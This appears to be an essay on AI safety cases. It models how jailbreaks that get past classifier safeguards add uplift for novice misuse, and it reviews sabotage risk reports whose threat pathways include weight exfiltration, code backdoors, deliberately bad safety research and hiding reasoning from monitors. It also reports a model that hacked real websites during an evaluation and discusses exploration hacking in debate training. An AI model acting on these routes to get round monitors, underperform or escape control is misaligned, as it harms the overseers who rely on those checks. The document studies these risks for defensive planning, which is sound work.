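Between these lengths, the chance of success changes linearly. It never falls below the success rate without the assistant, because a novice can always ignore it.

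Without the assistant, the expected number of successes is 10 × (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.041 a year. With the unguarded assistant it is 0.42, so the uplift is about 0.38 successes a year. Multiplying this by *D* would give the expected added harm a year.

If the safeguards add a fixed delay of two months, one-month attempts run out of time before they get any help, so their success rate stays at the original 0.1%. Three-month attempts get one month of help, which gives a 2% success rate, and six-month attempts get four months, which gives 8%. The total is 0.146 successes a year, and the uplift is 0.105. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

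| Delay from safeguards | One-month attempts | Three-month attempts | Six-month attempts | Uplift (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 12% | 0.379 |
| One month | 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 0.185 |
| Two months | 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 0.105 |
| Three months | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 0.040 |
| Four months | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.020 |
| Five months | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0 |

The first month of delay removes about half of the uplift, but the fifth removes only 0.02. With a four-month delay, all the remaining uplift comes from the one attempt in ten that lasts six months. A developer would then learn more from studying how many people are that persistent than from testing typical novices again.

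Some mitigations act outside the assistant. Better emergency services or better-protected infrastructure could reduce *D*, the damage from each success. Suppose the developer's safeguards add a two-month delay, and the developer can either add two more months or pay for work that halves *D*. In units of today's *D*, the longer delay cuts uplift from 0.105 to 0.02, and halving *D* cuts it to 0.053. If the threshold is 0.05, only the longer delay brings uplift below it.

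The comparison is closer if the developer counts total harm, including the successes that would have happened anyway. Two more months of delay would reduce the total from 0.146 to 0.061, and halving the damage would reduce it to 0.073. After a four-month delay, a fifth month would reduce the total to 0.041, but halving the damage would reduce it to about 0.03. A developer that ranks mitigations only by uplift will therefore undervalue work that protects people from every source of the harm, including other companies' models. Halving the damage would also still reduce harm if the safeguards failed.

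### Delays in real tests

Real red teams have measured delays much shorter than two months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early version of the company's classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

Fifty hours is just over a week of full-time work, and in the invented example it would reduce uplift only from 0.38 to 0.32. This estimate is too pessimistic for novices, since the other 335 people never finished and the jailbreaks usually gave less detailed answers than an unguarded model would. But the paper requires testers who are more competent than the average novice, so that the risk estimate errs on the high side. With such testers, the developer would have to show that bans and patching add most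 of the delay. Clymer and colleagues also warn that tests with too many cautious assumptions could end up "crying wolf".

The delay also changes quickly. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time it needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Automation shortens the delay. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties had run for weeks to months. Few novices have such a system today, but once they can get one, the developer has to give its red team the same tools, and a delay measured in hours of human work will be out of date.

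### When the safeguards suddenly fail

A red-team test before release can't rule out that someone will later publish a universal jailbreak. The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing throughout the deployment and promises to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold. It may strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the assistant.

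To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which the safeguards stop working entirely on a chosen day. Attempts begin at random times. Each follows the guarded success curve until that day, then continues along the unguarded curve from the point with the same chance of success. In the invented example, an attempt that had reached a 2% chance of success would join the unguarded curve at the one-month point and reach 6% two months later. The simulation repeats this many times and averages the results.

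With the paper's example inputs, the risk passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. It rose slowly because each attempt takes a long time. The developer promises to respond within a month of noticing the danger, so it has about two months to notice. If the red team doesn't find the jailbreak in that time, responding within a month doesn't keep the risk below the threshold.

The paper's pseudo-code appears to double-count the progress an attempt made before the safeguards failed, so an attempt at 2% would jump to 4% as soon as they failed. If the actual simulation did the same, it overstated the risk, and the developer would have more than three months.

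The speed of response to jailbreaks can be ranked with the other mitigations. In the invented example, attempts last 2.1 months on average, so about 1.75 are under way at any time. An unguarded assistant raises each attempt's chance of success by two percentage points per month. A universal jailbreak therefore adds at most 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.035 successes for every month that it works. If the safeguards normally add four months of delay, but once a year a universal jailbreak appears and works for three months, the uplift is up to 0.125 successes per year, of which up to 0.105 comes from the jailbreak.

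| Improvement | Uplift removed |
|---|---|
| A fifth month of delay | 0.02 |
| Fixing the jailbreak in one month instead of three | Up to 0.07 |
| Halving the damage from each success | Up to 0.063 |

In this example, faster fixes help about three times as much as stronger safeguards, and roughly as much as halving the damage. A developer that looked only at its red-team results would focus on the fifth month.

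Real developers have some evidence on how fast they can respond. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months to fix. It also promised to investigate and correct, within 30 days, any change that could materially weaken its argument. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public, but those it had found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills before release, which would probably help. The developer also needs to know which jailbreaks to fix first, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity.

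### The whole argument

The developer can now combine the tests, the uplift model and its promises about how it will respond into one safety case. The table simplifies the claims that support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence in the paper | Mitigations it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests | None |
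| The main test is cautious | Strong, well-paid testers, representative requests, realistic safeguards | Refusal training, classifiers, patching |
| The test of bans is cautious | A second red team, with experts' adjustments | Identity checks, bans |
| The uplift model overstates the current risk, if anything | Experts' judgement | None |
| The simulation covers a sudden failure | Experts' judgement of its assumptions | None |
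| The developer will correct problems within a month | Its written procedures | Continuous testing, bounty, power to restrict access |
| The forecast risk for the next month is below the threshold | The results above | All of these |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its written procedures, and the lack of outsiders able to remove them | Unstated |

The case needs all of these claims. The first is an inability argument about everyone except novices, and it gets weaker as models improve. For novel weapons, where the concern is better-resourced groups, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give the relevant people significant uplift, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

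The last claim has the weakest support, because the evidence covers the developer's intentions and attacks by outsiders but not mistakes. The Next Web describes one such mistake, in which Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

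Anthropic already had a check that might have caught this gap. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, it reported that it regularly sent identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to see whether the classifiers blocked the same content. It did not list the contractors' platforms. The mitigation missing from the claim that safeguards stay in place is a complete inventory of the ways to access the model, with the same test run on each.

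### Assumptions that could change the ranking

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to succeed | A short burst of help may be enough |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | The assistant, or news of a jailbreak, may attract more people |
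| Attempts are independent | People share methods |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It may also make a success more harmful |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They may switch to requests that are easier to get past the safeguards |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | They may gain from many answers at once |

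Errors in *a* or *D* multiply every figure equally, so they don't change the order of the safeguards, but they can change whether a figure exceeds the threshold. With thirty attempts a year instead of ten, an uplift of 0.02 would become 0.06 and exceed the threshold of 0.05.

Sharing jailbreaks is more serious because it can reverse the ranking of two sets of safeguards. Suppose one set delays everyone by three months, while another delays half of the novices by eight months but the other half find a shared jailbreak and lose no time. The second set has the longer average delay, four months against three, but its uplift is about 0.19, nearly five times the 0.04 of the first. The developer has to calculate the uplift for each group and then average the results, because averaging the delays first would lead it to choose the wrong safeguards.

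The assumption about time can also change the order. Suppose successes with the assistant's help are three times as harmful as others. With a four-month delay, only the six-month attempts get any help, and their harm, measured in ordinary successes, rises from 0.04 to 0.12. The uplift is then 0.10 rather than 0.02, so reducing the damage matters more than it seemed.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether it recurs. Finding a lasting jailbreak delays a novice once, while bans and patching delay them repeatedly. If recurring delays double the time each request takes, the success rates for the three lengths of attempt are 1%, 3% and 6%, and the uplift is 0.169. A one-off delay of two months is better overall, with an uplift of 0.105, but it leaves the most persistent novices with a success rate of 8% rather than 6%. Recurring delays would be the better choice if experts came to think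 that most attempts last six months.

Conservative inputs are right for deciding whether the risk is below the threshold, but they may lead a developer to rank safeguards wrongly if it is very cautious about one and realistic about another. Tests with experts, for example, understate how much the classifiers slow down novices. To rank the safeguards, the developer should repeat the calculation with its best estimates.

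### The dispute over the inputs

Anthropic declined to quantify the risk when it defended its safeguards in May 2025, arguing that nobody could yet ground such a number in solid real-world statistics. Instead, it aimed to identify the most likely pathways and put significant obstacles in them. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

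*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) offers a way to show that uncertainty. It estimates separately how many people would try, how many attempts each would make in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage would follow. Experts give a range for each value, and a computer draws from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible results. The method covers the same factors as the uplift model in more detail, and was developed using the example of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

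Separating the number of people from the number of attempts would also let a developer account for deterrence. The uplift model counts reports to the police only if they slow a novice down. It leaves out any benefit from persuading some people never to start.

The uplift model, like the confidence calculations, is better for comparing mitigations than for approving a release, because whether uplift is below the threshold depends directly on *a*, *D* and a distribution of attempts that nobody has observed.

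### Harms that happen too fast

The argument for a one-month response depends on attempts taking months. If a novice could cause the harm within days, it would happen before the developer noticed the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem. They add that the case is hard to make when a harm can be caused in many ways, as with cyberattacks, because the red team's requests can't represent them all.

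A slow project could also need only a little help. Anthropic assumes that novices need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but concedes that someone might draw up a detailed plan in a short time and carry it out without further help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is likely enough to worry about, because a group may be stuck on one or two problems that a single conversation could solve.

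This would make a fast response less valuable. Suppose one session with an unguarded assistant raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points, and further sessions add nothing. If everyone learns of a jailbreak at once, the expected number of successes among the 1.75 attempts under way rises by about 0.09 on the first day. New attempts then add 0.04 each month. Cutting the response time from a month to a day would therefore remove about a third of the harm, compared with nearly all of it in the original example.

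For harms like these, the developer has to rely on measures that work before anyone finds a jailbreak. It could give only vetted users access to the dangerous abilities, or remove the relevant material from the training data as far as legitimate uses allow. Current methods of making a trained model forget the material afterwards are fragile, and researchers have found ways around them. Reducing the damage from each successful attempt still helps, however quickly the harm happens.

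## What developers learned from writing cases for real models

Unlike the imaginary developer in the misuse example, Anthropic (2025) could not choose its own numbers when it wrote its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, a model that people were already using. The company defined sabotage as harmful actions that the model takes by itself and that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as tampering with the results of safety research. The report did not cover misuse by people.

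Anthropic wrote the report for practice and to find gaps in its safeguards. It didn't need the report to release the model, because its safety framework would require such an argument only for more capable models. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the company had published sketches of such arguments but had never completed one, and that they knew of none from any other frontier developer.

The work took about six months. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the 60-page report followed in late October. It concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. By then Anthropic had released three newer models, and the report covered only one of them. The report came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4, so it was useful mainly for what it taught the company about its mitigations.

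### Three arguments that didn't hold up

Bowman said that the team started with an idea that was common among AI safety researchers. They would make three largely independent arguments:

- **Capability:** the model isn't able to commit catastrophic sabotage.
- **Alignment:** the model doesn't intend to, and never will.
- **Control:** if the model tried, the company would notice and step in before anything too bad happened.

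The attraction is that, as with independent layers of safeguards, all three would have to fail at once.

None of the three arguments was strong enough. The capability argument was dubious for simple kinds of sabotage because models could already do a fair amount of harm if nobody was trying to stop them. The alignment argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but the team couldn't rule out rare cases in which something unusual in a conversation made a model act out of character. The team knew what the control argument would need, but Bowman thought no frontier developer had all the necessary infrastructure, partly because close monitoring conflicts with users' privacy.

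The three arguments weren't independent either. In the pilot report, Anthropic explains that limits on Opus 4's abilities are often the reason for trusting a simple monitor or a simple test of the model's goals, since a more able model might undermine both. A big enough jump in ability would therefore weaken all three arguments at once.

The team replaced the three big arguments with a few dozen small claims and nine threat pathways, and wrote a couple of pages on how the evidence fitted together for each pathway. Three general claims remained: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. These claims are reassuring about any harm that requires long and careful work, but much less so about harm that a single action could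 cause, so for those harms the company had to look at its specific safeguards.

### Rating the mitigations on each pathway

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It then rated each mitigating factor as strong, moderate or weak. Evidence about the model's goals counts for more when the harm requires frequent misbehaviour than when one or two actions would be enough, because a model that misbehaved often would probably have done so in tests.

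Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) uses the same method, so the ratings are comparable. The ratings for the model's lack of dangerous goals didn't change on any pathway that appears in both reports.

| Pathway | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring, 2025 | Monitoring, 2026 | Other factors that Anthropic downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times over | Strong | Weak | Weak | Little reliance on AI for this research (moderate to weak) |
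| Sabotaging a few important experiments | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Putting backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Leaking company information | Moderate | Weak | Not listed | |
| Copying its own weights to an outside server and running there | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Security of the weights, and the difficulty of paying its own way (both moderate to weak) |
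| Running unauthorised inside the company | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Limits on the model's abilities (moderate to not listed) |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Little use of the model there (moderate to weak) |
| Distorting the advice that reaches governments | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Restricted use of the model there (strong to moderate) |

Anthropic lowered seven ratings between its 2025 and 2026 reports and raised none, partly because researchers were relying on the models more. For example, the company increased its estimate of how much deliberately bad work by a model could lengthen a safety experiment, from at most triple the time to at most quadruple.

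In the pilot, Anthropic said that the security measures protecting its model weights gave fairly strong assurance against agents less capable than a human expert. The same measures give less assurance as models approach that level, even if nobody has weakened them. A developer therefore can't copy a safeguard's rating from one safety case into the next.

The overall conclusion in February 2026 was still "very low but not negligible". Anthropic used words for its ratings and had no rule for combining them, so the overall rating could stay the same when individual ratings changed. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, it also reclassified its February assessment as "low". Someone who had compared the two tables in February would already have had a reason to doubt the overall rating.

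Leaking company information, the pilot's least well-defended pathway, is missing from the 2026 list. Anthropic had considered a leak the most likely of the nine pathways to cause a significant incident, because leaks are relatively hard to defend against and would fit its existing concerns about Opus 4's behaviour. But it also thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways. It declined to rank the nine by expected harm because it wasn't confident enough in its estimates.

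### What the team found while writing

The team spent most of the six months gathering information. Bowman said they kept asking what would happen if the model did a particular strange thing, including who would see it, whom that person would tell, which automatic systems would raise an alarm, and how quickly somebody would respond. Answering these questions for many scenarios meant talking to hundreds of people. Most of the answers concern staff, permissions and internal tools, so a developer could not have learned them by studying only its model.

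Bowman gave two examples of how the exercise helped with planning. The team found that two or three of the threat pathways depended on a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, which gave the company a reason to fix it. The problem had presumably seemed minor until the team traced several pathways back to it. The team also realised that an interpretability method, a way of studying a model's inner workings, could make part of the argument much stronger, though the company hadn't made it a priority.

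Bowman didn't name the method or say whether anyone had fixed the permissions, and the pilot's published list of possible mitigations has no separate entry for either. The February 2026 report includes a section on interpretability investigations of Opus 4.6. That fits the lesson, but Anthropic doesn't present the section as a result of the pilot.

The best-documented change was to training. While writing the pilot, Anthropic acknowledged that it had trained Opus 4 in a way that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. This mattered because several pathways depended on people or monitors reading that reasoning. Anthropic moved away from the practice with its next models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues wrote that lessons from drafting and reviewing the report had supported training changes meant to make reasoning more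 faithful and easier to monitor, and that the work had led them to revise their threat models substantially.

### Ten proposals for further work

An appendix to the pilot lists ten projects that would strengthen the case. Anthropic wrote the list mainly to help set its own priorities. Six are mitigations, and the table shows what the company has since reported about each.

| Proposed mitigation | Anthropic's estimate of its effect | Later reports |
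|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring of most internal use | More than a tenfold reduction in risk, if the monitor could step in | A similar goal on the public roadmap, due January 2027 |
| Monitoring tools that teams can easily add to experimental agents | Up to half of the risk | Monitors that block some risky actions of some agents, February 2026 |
| More training aimed at alignment | Substantially stronger assurance | Progress with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
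| Automatic review of more code changes | Significant | Review of code entering shared codebases, as advice only, February 2026 |
| Regular audits of who uses computing power for what | More than trivial | Monitoring still rated weak on the pathway this would help, February 2026 |
| Filters and an audit trail for fine-tuning data | Significant for near-future models | A related check of training data, later dropped |

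Only the first two proposals have numerical estimates, and the estimates imply that the proposals depend on each other. If monitoring experimental agents would halve the risk, at least half of the risk must come from those agents, because monitoring an agent can't remove risk that comes from somewhere else. A broad monitor that left them out could then halve the risk at best, not reduce it tenfold. A team that ranked the list by estimated effect would start with the broad monitor and might postpone the tools that the monitor needs.

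The estimates also assume that a monitor would recognise sabotage when shown it. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had tested parts of its automatic monitoring but not the whole process. It had also put only modest effort into checking how reliably employees report bad behaviour by models. Testing both more thoroughly would be a natural next step, since Anthropic's argument relies on detecting such behaviour.

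The other four projects would improve the evidence without directly lowering the risk. They are more realistic tests, better measures of whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, better tuning of the tests for sabotage skills, and a check of whether a model does worse work when that work would limit its future freedom. Anthropic had already run a small pilot of this check, but it wasn't sensitive enough to detect subtle underperformance.

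The list has no effort estimates, owners or dates, which a plan of work needs. Without effort estimates, a reader can't apply the scoring methods that divide by effort.

### Conditions that act as safeguards

Both reports end with a table of load-bearing claims and the events that would put each one in doubt. Anthropic included it to show when a report would stop applying to newer models, but the table also works as a list of things to protect. Some entries are ordinary safeguards, such as the security measures that make it hard to copy the weights. Others are facts about how people work or what the world is like:

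- Many employees can see what the model does. The claim would be in doubt if the model worked somewhere that fewer than 25 technical staff could see its behaviour.
- People take part in every critical safety and security function, and know enough to spot serious problems.
- Progress is gradual. A model fine-tuned with at least five times as many training episodes as the previous one would call this into question.
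- No major government relies heavily on a Claude model for important decisions.

A manager who automated the last human step in a safety team's work would probably think of it as a productivity gain, but it would also remove a mitigation from the safety case. The company controls its pace of progress, but nobody is responsible for treating that pace as a safeguard, and the company has little control over how governments use its models. A hazard log should include such conditions, with someone responsible for noticing when one changes.

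The 2026 report adds a claim that Anthropic's model isn't capable enough to defeat the safeguards around it. A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, is the warning sign. Anthropic doesn't regard any one test as sufficient, but a threshold agreed in advance is harder to explain away than a general promise to be careful.

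### A formula for the risk

By August 2026, Anthropic had made its method more formal. It grouped the covered risk into three kinds of misalignment and, by thezvi's account, treated the risk from each kind as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that mitigations fail to prevent

The last factor counts mitigations separately, which the earlier ratings did not do. The table shows Anthropic's claims about each kind of mitigation.

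| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would the company mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

thezvi accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, since nobody knows how to measure the factors. It is still useful for deciding what sort of work to do. Known misalignment exists already, so the company can reduce that risk only by limiting the harm, unless it trains the misalignment away. For unknown misalignment across many situations, the argument depends almost entirely on the misalignment not being there. Better tests should therefore come before better monitoring for that kind. thezvi goes further and rejects "somewhat likely". Misalignment of this kind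 would by definition have escaped notice, so the company would be unlikely to have mitigated it.

Most of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to hide misbehaviour from the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without it. Its separate arguments in 2025 shared a hidden reliance on this claim, and in 2026 the company listed the claim first. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less so. Gathering evidence about it should take priority.

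Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, reasoning that its tests would have been reliable enough to find them. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely, argues that neither capability tests nor auditing games (exercises in which researchers try to uncover a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model) are strong evidence that Anthropic's tests were that reliable.

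Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, describes checks for problems at an earlier stage than those in the pilot. It has a separate part on monitoring the training process, including a red team's attempts to test that monitoring.

### From the reports to a roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists the mitigations the company plans for each capability threshold, and the roadmap describes them in more detail. Anthropic's risk report from the same month, the first under the policy's third version, also refers readers to the roadmap for the company's plans. Anthropic says in the roadmap that publishing the goals should help departments that don't normally work together to coordinate.

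The roadmap goal that most closely matches the pilot report is called "eyes on everything". By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour. This resembles the pilot's first proposal, though it also covers human insiders and outside attackers. It's reasonable to suspect a connection, but the roadmap doesn't credit any of its goals to the pilot report, and the public documents don't establish one.

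The pilot also proposed that people and models check samples of fine-tuning data for signs of tampering. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of a similar check, of a sample of training data and rewards against its published principles for Claude's character. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and by October the company had stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. The two checks had different aims, so this doesn't show that the pilot's proposal was bad, but it does show the value of trying a mitigation on a small scale before building an argument on it.

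The August report lists four mitigations that Anthropic plans to have in place before its models can automate AI research, and all four are goals from the roadmap. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed, shows what happened to three of them.

| Planned mitigation | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on security | Completed as prototypes, without much work on matching physical security |
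| "Eyes on everything" | Open, due January 2027 |
| Systematic tests of alignment, using interpretability and red teams | Carried out, with less red-teaming than planned; the company retired the dated goal |
| Internal red-teaming that beats the public bounties | Completed about three months early |

Anthropic has retired the third goal, but it still expects to run alignment tests consistently by the time its models can automate research. The public no longer has a date by which to judge the plan.

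The archive also records that in May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security, including isolated networks, by four and a half months. It moved the people working on it to a long list of ordinary security improvements, because security depends on the weakest link and because early discussions had made Anthropic doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

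For another goal, a written analysis led to a mitigation, although the analysis wasn't a safety case. Anthropic promised an internal report on how long it should keep customers' data, since data it deletes at once can't help it detect misuse. It finished the report in March 2026 and then began a major project to change data retention for certain future models. It chose not to set a public goal for that project, saying its internal processes would keep the work on track.

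A roadmap also needs to say what happens if a risk arrives early, including what would trigger further mitigation, because developers can't plan the work without a trigger. thezvi thinks the August report falls short here. On backdoors in code, Anthropic says it believes further mitigation is possible and that it would invest what was necessary if required. thezvi wants Anthropic to say what would make it required and what the work would involve, and to commit to doing it when that point comes.

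Some improvements in the reports were never on the roadmap. The pilot concluded that much of the risk comes from Anthropic's own use of its models, where the models have the most access. By August 2026, the company was holding a formal review before it used a new model internally. It gave its most capable internal model, known only as Model 2, to teams with better controls first.

### What outsiders could confirm

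Nearly all the information about planning comes from Anthropic itself, including its accounts of the importance of the file permissions, the interpretability method and the estimated effects of the ten proposals. Anthropic also decides when it has met a goal. For internal red-teaming, it designed the system, chose the comparison with the bounties and judged the result. Outsiders can at least use the archive to see when a date or the wording of a goal changes.

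The company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted version of the pilot and let it request information from many parts of the company. METR agreed that the risk was low and recommended its own mitigations, including better tracking of incidents and filtering of training data. METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6. These reviews support the company's assessment of the risk, but they don't show whether writing the reports changed its priorities.

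Several of Anthropic's claims assume that it would notice if its models misbehaved. But thezvi points out that during one of Anthropic's evaluations a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, which led to three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review of past records, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. This happened in tests, and the company's monitoring of everyday internal use may work better. Still, a developer that claims in a safety case that it would notice misbehaviour should support that claim with evidence, for example by staging incidents and counting how many its staff detect.

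### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached a critical capability level, the point at which the model could cause severe harm without mitigations. That version extends the reviews to some large internal deployments.

OpenAI's equivalent of a safety case is the Safeguards Report, which the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for. The report matches the ways a model could cause severe harm with the safeguards against each, and assesses the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Listing safeguards this way could help with planning, since a pathway to harm with few safeguards is an obvious place to start.

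Both policies are rules for approving models. Unlike Bowman's account of the file permissions, neither describes a time when writing the argument changed what the company worked on next. The evidence for planning benefits therefore comes from one developer and is thin, though other companies may have had similar experiences that they haven't described.

Bowman hoped that other developers would write such reports, if only because they are a good source of plans for future mitigations. He advised anyone who expected to need a good report within a year or two to start very early and do an adequate job now.

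## Choosing research by drafting cases for future systems

Bowman's team wrote about a model that people were already using. A developer can also choose research by writing a safety case for a system that doesn't exist yet. The case describes the future system and its setting, sets out the argument that would show the system is safe enough, and marks the claims that nobody can currently support, which become the research agenda.

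### Sketches and templates

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a sketch as a best guess at the argument for one particular system, and a template as a rough argument that developers fill in for their own systems. Goemans and colleagues' argument about hacking is a template, because each developer supplies its own attackers, tests and pass marks.

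Whoever writes a sketch has to invent such details. In the AI Security Institute's example, a red team tries to break the restrictions on a model, and the sketch has to specify where the model runs, what the restrictions are, and whether the red team may keep trying new jailbreaks. These guesses make a sketch less general than a template, but the institute argues that readers can find holes more easily in a detailed argument. Developers are supposed to fill in the blanks in a template, whereas a blank in a sketch usually means that nobody knows what to put there.

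### A sketch based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The model might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company has to argue that the model is honest, because it can't argue that the model is incapable of sabotage. Rewarding good answers during training isn't enough, because people can no longer reliably tell which answers are good.

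The proposed solution is to train the model through debate. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another copy, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The debate then moves to one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a human judge, or a simulation of one, to decide. The judge's decision determines the rewards.

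After training, the model works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question that would take people a week or two to answer, and it returns a paper after perhaps 12 hours. The company then resets the datacentre. Copies of the model debate whether the paper is sound, and the company uses it only if it passes every time. The company also continues to train the model by debate on everything it does.

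The safety case has four main claims.

| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement | The model may be holding back |
| A model that plays well is nearly always right | A proof about the rules of the debate | Human judges may make systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low during use | Training continues | This fails if a single error could be catastrophic |
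| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The isolated datacentre, and the resets | The model may coordinate between runs |

A calculation can support the fourth claim. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run and needs at least 15 bad ones to sabotage a paper. If 0.5% of its actions are bad, at random, the chance of 15 or more in one run is about 0.02%. At 1%, the chance is about 8%, and the company would have to make sabotage require about 23 bad actions to bring it back to 0.02%. The safety case also depends on the resets, because if the model could carry a plan across three runs, the chance would be over 50% even at the original 0.5% rate.

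The calculation is too optimistic if the model can choose when to err. An error rate of 0.5% allows 500 bad actions over 100 runs, and the model needs only 15 of them in a single run. UK AISI's alignment team describes this as the worst case for safety, because the usual theory treats the remaining errors as random.

### What nobody could support

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues left two evidence boxes in their diagram empty. One belongs to the claim that the main way training could fail is "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might know a strong counterargument and never use it, and its results would then level off as if it were playing its best. Nobody has a reliable method for ruling this out. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and continue training the estimator against it. If the prover's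 rewards don't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back.

The other empty box concerns stability, which means that small changes in the estimator's probabilities don't change the final answer. The debate rules rely on stability to handle obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. But when a question isn't stable, the debate returns no answer. This makes the method less useful but not unsafe, which is a reason to work on exploration hacking first.

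The team expected getting good human judgement to be among the hardest parts. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Researchers could test judges on mathematics questions with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge questions that have no known answer. This gap also limits the value of closing the first one, because if judges reward wrong answers, a model that explores more thoroughly will only get better at finding wrong answers that they reward.

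### From gaps to grants

The sketch became the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda, published in May 2025. The alignment team plans to turn each gap into a self-contained problem and pay specialists from other fields to work on it. Pfau (2025) described the aim in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* as funding as many attempts at each problem as possible. The team listed seven empirical problems and seven theoretical ones. One of the fourteen is to train a model to hack its own exploration on purpose, then look for ways to prevent it. Another is to find out whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice when AI systems debate. The team estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

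Some results followed quickly. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and two colleagues proved in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. UK AISI also published posts on systematic human error and on "unexploitable search", which is meant to stop a model from choosing, among many acceptable answers, the one that serves a hidden aim.

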